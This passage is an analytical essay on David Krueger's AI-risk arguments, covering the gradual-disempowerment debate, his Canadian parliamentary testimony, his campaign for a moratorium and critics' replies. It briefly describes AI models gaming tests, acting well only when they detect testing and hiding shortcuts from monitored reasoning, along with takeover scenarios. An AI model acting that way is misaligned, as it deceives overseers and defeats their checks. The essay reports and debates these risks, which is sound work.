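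Kulveit replied that formal ownership may not bring real control. British tax officials collect money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that English kings had lost their power through rebellion and the threat of it, which is closer to an ordinary AI takeover. Kulveit's stronger point is that culture shapes people's preferences, which Davidson treats as a check on what AI produces. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that relying on misalignment is hardly a weakness in the argument, since current systems are not aligned. Davidson tried to construct the best version of the scenario, in which companies compete to sell AI that flatters users and plays down long-term dangers, and found it more convincing than he had expected.

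The commentary *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* names two other sceptics, Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger. Roger wanted a simple, plausible story that ended with AI, rather than shareholders or dictators, in control. Greenblatt debated a defender of the paper, who imagined two competing teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the defender expected A to win and its people to lose control.

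Greenblatt answered that if alignment were solved, B's AI could compete just as hard while leaving people to decide how the resources are ultimately used. People would then give up almost nothing by staying in charge. If alignment were not solved, B might have to spend an extra month on safety. Suppose the winner takes everything and B's lead is equally likely to be anywhere between minus three and plus three months. B would still be ahead after the delay in a third of cases, and if the safety work has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, B wins safely one time in six instead of one time in two. Greenblatt would blame that loss on misalignment, not on gradual disempowerment. The disagreement is largely about whether keeping control requires a single sacrifice or repeated ones as people hand more decisions to AI.

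Jedlička (2026) makes a different, sociological criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, and that the society they describe slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People who lose jobs and influence may organize, and even before advanced AI arrives, fear of it could cause serious conflict. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but mainly to argue that AI's influence over culture and behaviour could make it harder for people to coordinate. Neither side can yet know which effect will be stronger. Krueger himself is campaigning to create the kind of opposition that Jedlička finds missing from their account.

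### What are long lists good for?

An agenda guides research only if it gives someone a reason to do one thing instead of another. Critch and Krueger decline to rank their 29 directions. They also write that researchers will probably pursue many of them for unrelated reasons, and that none is guaranteed to help. If a direction turns out to be useless or harmful, that doesn't show they were wrong to include it. The 2024 agenda has far more dissertation-sized questions than any one research group could take on. Anwar and colleagues encourage readers to choose the sections that best match their interests, so a student could follow the agenda without changing plans.

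The reply is that the lists are meant to help people find a problem to work on. Anwar and colleagues wrote mainly for junior researchers and people new to the field, so they made each challenge self-contained and kept the technical ones accessible to a first-year graduate student. Someone choosing a dissertation topic needs one manageable question and some background, not a ranking of all 200. This is a good defence of the lists as a guide for students, but they are less useful to a funder who has to choose between studying in-context learning and studying unemployment.

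Anwar and colleagues did narrow their list, favouring problems that were not speculative, were ready for research and mattered for current or forthcoming language models. That makes the agenda easier to act on, though it fits awkwardly with Krueger's concern about extinction, which many researchers would call speculative. After the 2020 agenda, Critch went further in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, assessing existing fields by how much he thought they could help reduce existential risk. He expected existing incentives to produce most of the work on learning people's preferences and coping with unfamiliar data, and thought governance would be much harder. Unlike the original list, these assessments were specific enough to dispute. Rohin Shah disagreed with Critch's ranking and was more optimistic about governance.

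A broad agenda can also include risks that other research neglects. In 2020 most safety research was about getting one system to do what one person wanted, and an agenda confined to that problem would have covered little about society as a whole. Critch and Krueger included the economic displacement of humans and "human enfeeblement" among the social conditions that could lead to disaster, five years before the paper on gradual disempowerment. However, they set aside the case in which humanity could prevent its extinction at every step but never does. Krueger co-wrote both papers, so the connection may reflect his continued interest in the subject rather than the list's influence on anyone else.

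There is little evidence that either list has directed other people's research. One reader wrote a *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, but that doesn't show that anyone changed projects because of the 2020 agenda. Gradual disempowerment has had a clearer influence, perhaps because it is a single claim that people can model or dispute. Its supporters have started an index to track how much control people are losing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns a gradual disempowerment scenario into a flowchart, in which more capable AI spreads through the economy, takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. The paper proposes managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are still met.

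## Are Krueger's public warnings alarmist?

Krueger wants governments to stop companies from building more powerful AI systems, and does not think managing how AI enters society will be enough. Since 2025 he has argued for this in the press, before legislators and through his nonprofit, Evitable. Critics say that people who take this position exaggerate the danger, distract the public from harms AI already causes, help companies advertise their products, and ask for a halt that would be unworkable or too costly. Few of these critics mention Krueger by name.

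### The case he put to Parliament

On 2 February 2026, Krueger testified by video to the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons, where he had five minutes to set out his case. According to the official transcript (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026), he began by saying that AI companies are trying to build superintelligent AI, which he described as much smarter than people across the board and able to do anything a person can do, including physical work, better and more cheaply. He said that nobody knows how to control such a system. He added that researchers don't even understand how present systems work, despite thousands of papers, and that he doesn't expect any amount of money to change that in the foreseeable future.

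Safety tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The CoinRun agent, for example, would have passed every test that left the coin at the end of the level. A more capable model may also detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. This concern was part of why Krueger left the UK government's AI safety institute in early 2024. He told Mattila that he thought its testing gave false assurances, according to *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, which draws on two interviews from April and June 2026.

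Companies therefore try to give their systems the right goals. Krueger told the committee that they can do this only approximately, and that a small error might lead a superintelligent system to take resources people need to survive. "The plan is basically to roll the dice," he said. Even if the companies keep control, he expects AI to replace people throughout society, with near-total unemployment and political decisions that happen too fast for people to take part. He put superintelligence about five years away if nobody intervenes. He thinks governments can't wait for more evidence because they will need time to reach an international agreement.

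Krueger has given both a weaker and a stronger warning. In *AI is not inevitable*, the post announcing Evitable, he wrote that he did not mean people would definitely lose control of superhuman AI, only that the risk was big and not worth taking if there was any tolerable way to avoid it. But he told Mattila that, on the current trajectory, the end of humanity is "more likely than not". This stronger claim is a forecast, and he needs much better evidence to support it than to show that there is a substantial chance of disaster.

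### A halt instead of a slowdown

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wants AI development to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies should improve their models slowly enough for work on the risks to keep up, though he added that progress "will still seem fast". Krueger called such proposals "very, very welcome" but said they did not go far or fast enough. He told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*, that the world needed an "immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development", which means development of the most capable models. Amodei's plan would let companies keep building stronger models, whereas Krueger's would make them stop now, with no date for starting again.

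Krueger would enforce the halt through hardware. The largest AI systems cost companies hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and need huge numbers of specialized chips. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute and testified beside Krueger, said essentially one company makes these chips, using machines from one other company and designs from a handful. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Krueger mentions the milder options of tracking where the chips are and letting them run only approved types of AI. He thought it would be more robust to stop making the chips and stop building and maintaining the factories. He told Mattila the simplest course would be to also get rid of the giant AI data centres and recent chips, and leave people their ordinary computers.

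Evitable's task is to create public demand for this. In its funding proposal, Evitable planned to spend early 2026 on media appearances and message testing, then build alliances, and finally make AI prominent enough for the US midterm elections to serve as a "referendum" on frontier development. The proposal also lists ways the campaign could backfire, such as dividing people along party lines or damaging the reputation of AI safety researchers. To prevent these outcomes, Evitable promised to check facts carefully and avoid hyperbolic rhetoric. Krueger has not always avoided such rhetoric. In a 2026 opinion piece for Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he wrote of "deranged plans and ideologies" in the industry and called the present a "moment of temporary insanity".

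### Is the danger overstated?

In 2023 Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues published *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a long reply to the statement on extinction risk. Three of the four were at Mila. One of them, Guillaume Lajoie, had sat on Krueger's thesis committee, according to Krueger's CV. They do not name Krueger, but they attack an analogy he had used in *New Scientist*, that AI could outcompete people as people have outcompeted other species. They point out that less intelligent species have also wiped out more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, for example, spreading plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction. A species can destroy another by competing for resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and they argue that current AI does none of these. They add that a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep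 people alive, because people supply its energy, chips and raw materials.

The example of the plants supports Krueger's case as much as it weakens it. The plants killed without intelligence or malice, by changing the conditions other species needed, and in one of the scenarios Krueger described to Mattila, AI systems build so much computing infrastructure that they overheat the Earth. The argument that AI depends on people is stronger. Richards and colleagues accept that it would fail if machines could run everything from mining to chip-making without people, but they think such an economy is a long way off. Robotics develops much more slowly than software, and each step towards full automation would give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene.

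Krueger agrees that robotics lags behind, but he expects superhuman robots within about four years of superhuman AI, and he doubts that people will use the checkpoints. Fifty companies might each automate one part of the chain without anyone noticing that the whole chain no longer needs people. Even if someone noticed, stopping would still be hard. Krueger compares it to giving up fossil fuels, which everyone could do in principle but which requires coordination among people who profit from carrying on. AI company employees gave evidence for this in *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter from July 2026, where they wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Richards and colleagues are probably right that there will be warning signs, but competitive pressure may keep a company that sees one from stopping.

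Mattila, a sceptic who names Krueger, complained that nobody had shown him how extinction would happen, and argued that people who want to restrict basic freedoms carry the burden of proof. Krueger replied that nobody knows the details, and asked Mattila to imagine AI everywhere, directing weapons, factories and the distribution of resources. Mattila objected that a billion people live in abject poverty partly because societies are so good at resisting technology. Krueger answered that those who refuse AI will lose power to those who adopt it, and that the adopters will then hand their decisions to AI. Mattila conceded that this had become more convincing now that he and others let ChatGPT make personal choices for them. Still, most of Krueger's answer describes a world in which AI already controls nearly everything, and it does much less to show that people will let that happen.

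Richards and colleagues also compare extinction warnings to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. An infinite loss outweighs everything else at any probability above zero, so the wager leaves no reason to discuss how likely the loss is. This is a good objection to warnings that rely on a tiny probability, but Krueger's don't. In Common Dreams he cited a "one-in-six chance of doom" as the average researcher's estimate. An average can mislead here. If eight researchers in ten put the risk at 2 per cent and the other two at 75 per cent, the average is 16.6 per cent, or about one in six, although most of them consider disaster very unlikely. Krueger's own estimate, "more likely than not", is also at least three times the figure he cites. The average therefore doesn't support his forecast, though he can fairly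 say that many experts take the risk seriously.

Amodei objects to comparing AI risk to a roll of the dice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called it fundamentally wrong to think of AI as having a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Careful training probably lowers the risk, but developers also have to be able to tell whether it has worked.

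If a developer tries to stop a model from taking shortcuts by penalizing it whenever its written reasoning mentions one, the model might stop taking them or might only stop mentioning them. Someone who read only the reasoning could not tell the difference. Krueger told Mattila that Anthropic had a similar problem with a recent release. He said the company could not evaluate its models properly and was fairly sure the models detected that they were being tested. This is a critic's account of present models, and it leaves open whether anyone could control, or even catch, a system much smarter than its developers.

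Krueger's date is the easiest part of his case to dispute. Some well-informed people give similar dates. Aguirre told the same committee that, if progress continues, within one to five years AI could do any cognitive task a person can. In Common Dreams, Krueger cited Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AI to be improving itself by the middle of 2027 and thinks it could then go from human level to vastly superhuman within months. But Aguirre campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, and Krueger picked Kokotajlo to support his own argument, so their forecasts can't be taken as the view of the whole field. In 2023, Richards and colleagues wrote that AI researchers were far from agreeing that superintelligence was even possible, though progress has been rapid since.

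According to Amodei, progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026. *Pacing the Frontier*, written by AI company employees, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might accelerate everything else. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, dismisses the idea of AI that programs better versions of itself as something futurists have peddled since the 1960s. An old idea can still come true, and the people building these systems know better than outsiders how much of the work AI already does, though their employers also gain when progress looks fast. Superintelligence within five years is possible, but when Krueger told the committee that "many agree", he left out the people who don't. This matters because he also told the committee that there was no time to look for a perfect solution,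 which would be wrong if superintelligence is decades away.

There is no sign that Richards and his co-authors have changed their minds, but Amodei has partly changed his. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he warned against "doomerism" and criticized people who had called for extreme actions in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them. He did not name Krueger. Eight months later he wanted the whole industry to slow down, but he still did not want it to stop.

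### Present harms and company publicity

Some critics care more about what people neglect while discussing the danger than about whether it is real. Richards and colleagues argue that governments can pass only so many laws and researchers can study only so many problems, so a focus on extinction takes attention from surveillance, bias and lost jobs. The remedies can also conflict. Limiting the open release of AI models might make a rogue system less likely, but it could also make models harder to inspect and help a few companies dominate. *Nature* made a similar complaint in a June 2023 editorial. On the day the extinction statement came out, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control the technology.

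Krueger had partly anticipated this. In his 2023 *New Scientist* piece, published online as *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?*, he conceded that existential risk is more speculative than problems such as bias, but added that the basic solution is the same. He told the Canadian committee that independent experts should be able to examine what data companies use, including copyrighted work, and whether their training methods are known to cause addiction or dependency. Evitable also campaigns against mass unemployment and mass surveillance.

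But Krueger does put extinction first. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, January 2026) argues that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Critics object to this ranking, and a halt to more powerful AI would do little about a facial recognition system that police already use. The critics lack evidence, though, that attention to one danger reduces attention to others. At the February hearing, the witnesses and committee members discussed extinction, chatbots linked to child suicide, medical research and corporate secrecy in about an hour. One hearing can't settle the matter, but people there seem to have treated extinction and present harms as parts of the same problem, which is that nobody adequately oversees the companies.

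Critics also suspect that talk of superintelligence is good for business, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes this charge against Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who warn about the technology while racing to build it, and calls their warnings "politics masked as predictions". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf's main point is that the industry shouldn't regulate itself, which doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere. Krueger would probably agree, since he wants governments to take the decision away from the companies.

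Krueger told the committee that the idea that extinction risk is a "corporate PR stunt" is demonstrably false, because the worry is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, and companies can still profit from a fear they didn't invent. Krueger has little to gain from flattering firms he wants to stop, but he spreads some of their most flattering claims. In Common Dreams he quoted Altman on a "larval version" of self-improving AI and described an Anthropic model as too dangerous for public use. Although he advised readers to be somewhat sceptical of industry claims, he relied on them for much of his argument.

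Krueger also had evidence from a study he co-wrote, in which 20 of 25 leading researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers came from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as universities and nonprofits. Interviews with 25 people can't show what the whole field thinks, but they make it harder to dismiss the concern as advertising.

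### Could a halt work, and what would it cost?

Richards and colleagues asked in 2023 why people who really believed in the danger of AI didn't propose outlawing GPUs, the chips that run most AI. They meant to show that hardly anyone believed in it. Krueger now proposes something very close to a GPU ban, so whatever other faults his position may have, critics can't accuse him of avoiding its implications.

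An obvious fear about Krueger's proposal is that it would give the state too much power. Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on training frontier models in November 2026, and the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Mattila has a similar worry and adds that heavy regulation tends to favour companies with political connections.

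Krueger shares the fear of surveillance and uses it as an argument for his own plan. He described three futures to Mattila. Governments could let people use AI however they liked and hope for the best. They could allow powerful AI but forbid people to hand over important decisions to it, which would mean watching what everyone does on every computer. Or they could remove the means of producing advanced AI, which would let them watch a few factories and data centres instead of the whole population. The third option looks less intrusive than the second. But Krueger also says open copies of new models tend to appear within about a year, and closing the factories would not recall models people have already downloaded. The plan could hold back later, more powerful systems, but only if governments act before dangerous ones can run on ordinary computers.

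Stopping AI development could have large downsides. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness for which a cure arrived a few years later. He also thinks that if careful developers don't build AI, authoritarian governments may. Krueger rejects the claim that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, since neither could do so without the chips. He says less about the lost benefits. He told the committee that there might be cheaper ways to stop the race, but that getting rid of the chips would be worth the cost if necessary. People who accept his estimate of the danger will probably agree, but someone who puts it at 1 or 2 per cent and has a relative with an incurable disease may not.

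The diplomacy needed for a slowdown may be harder than the engineering. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks a slowdown could be more difficult to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Krueger argues that it should be easier in one respect, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and no country would have to give it up. But the chips and data centres do exist, and unlike warheads they make money for their owners. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop dangerous advances while preserving present, safe uses of AI. Their proposal answers the complaint that nobody has a plan, but governments would still have to want such a treaty.

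Krueger is no longer alone in asking for a halt. According to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*, dozens of other groups and experts want one too. More people inside the industry have backed a milder request. *Pacing the Frontier* gathered over 1,100 signatures from AI company employees and later reached 1,386, but the signatories asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published a bleak forecast in 2025, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

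Even the witnesses who testified beside Krueger in February wanted weaker restrictions than he did. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's founder, told the committee that he was "not talking about a pause on AI at all", only a pause on products that do more harm than good. Aguirre wanted to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. He also proposed building off-switches into AI chips, whereas Krueger wanted companies to stop making the chips.
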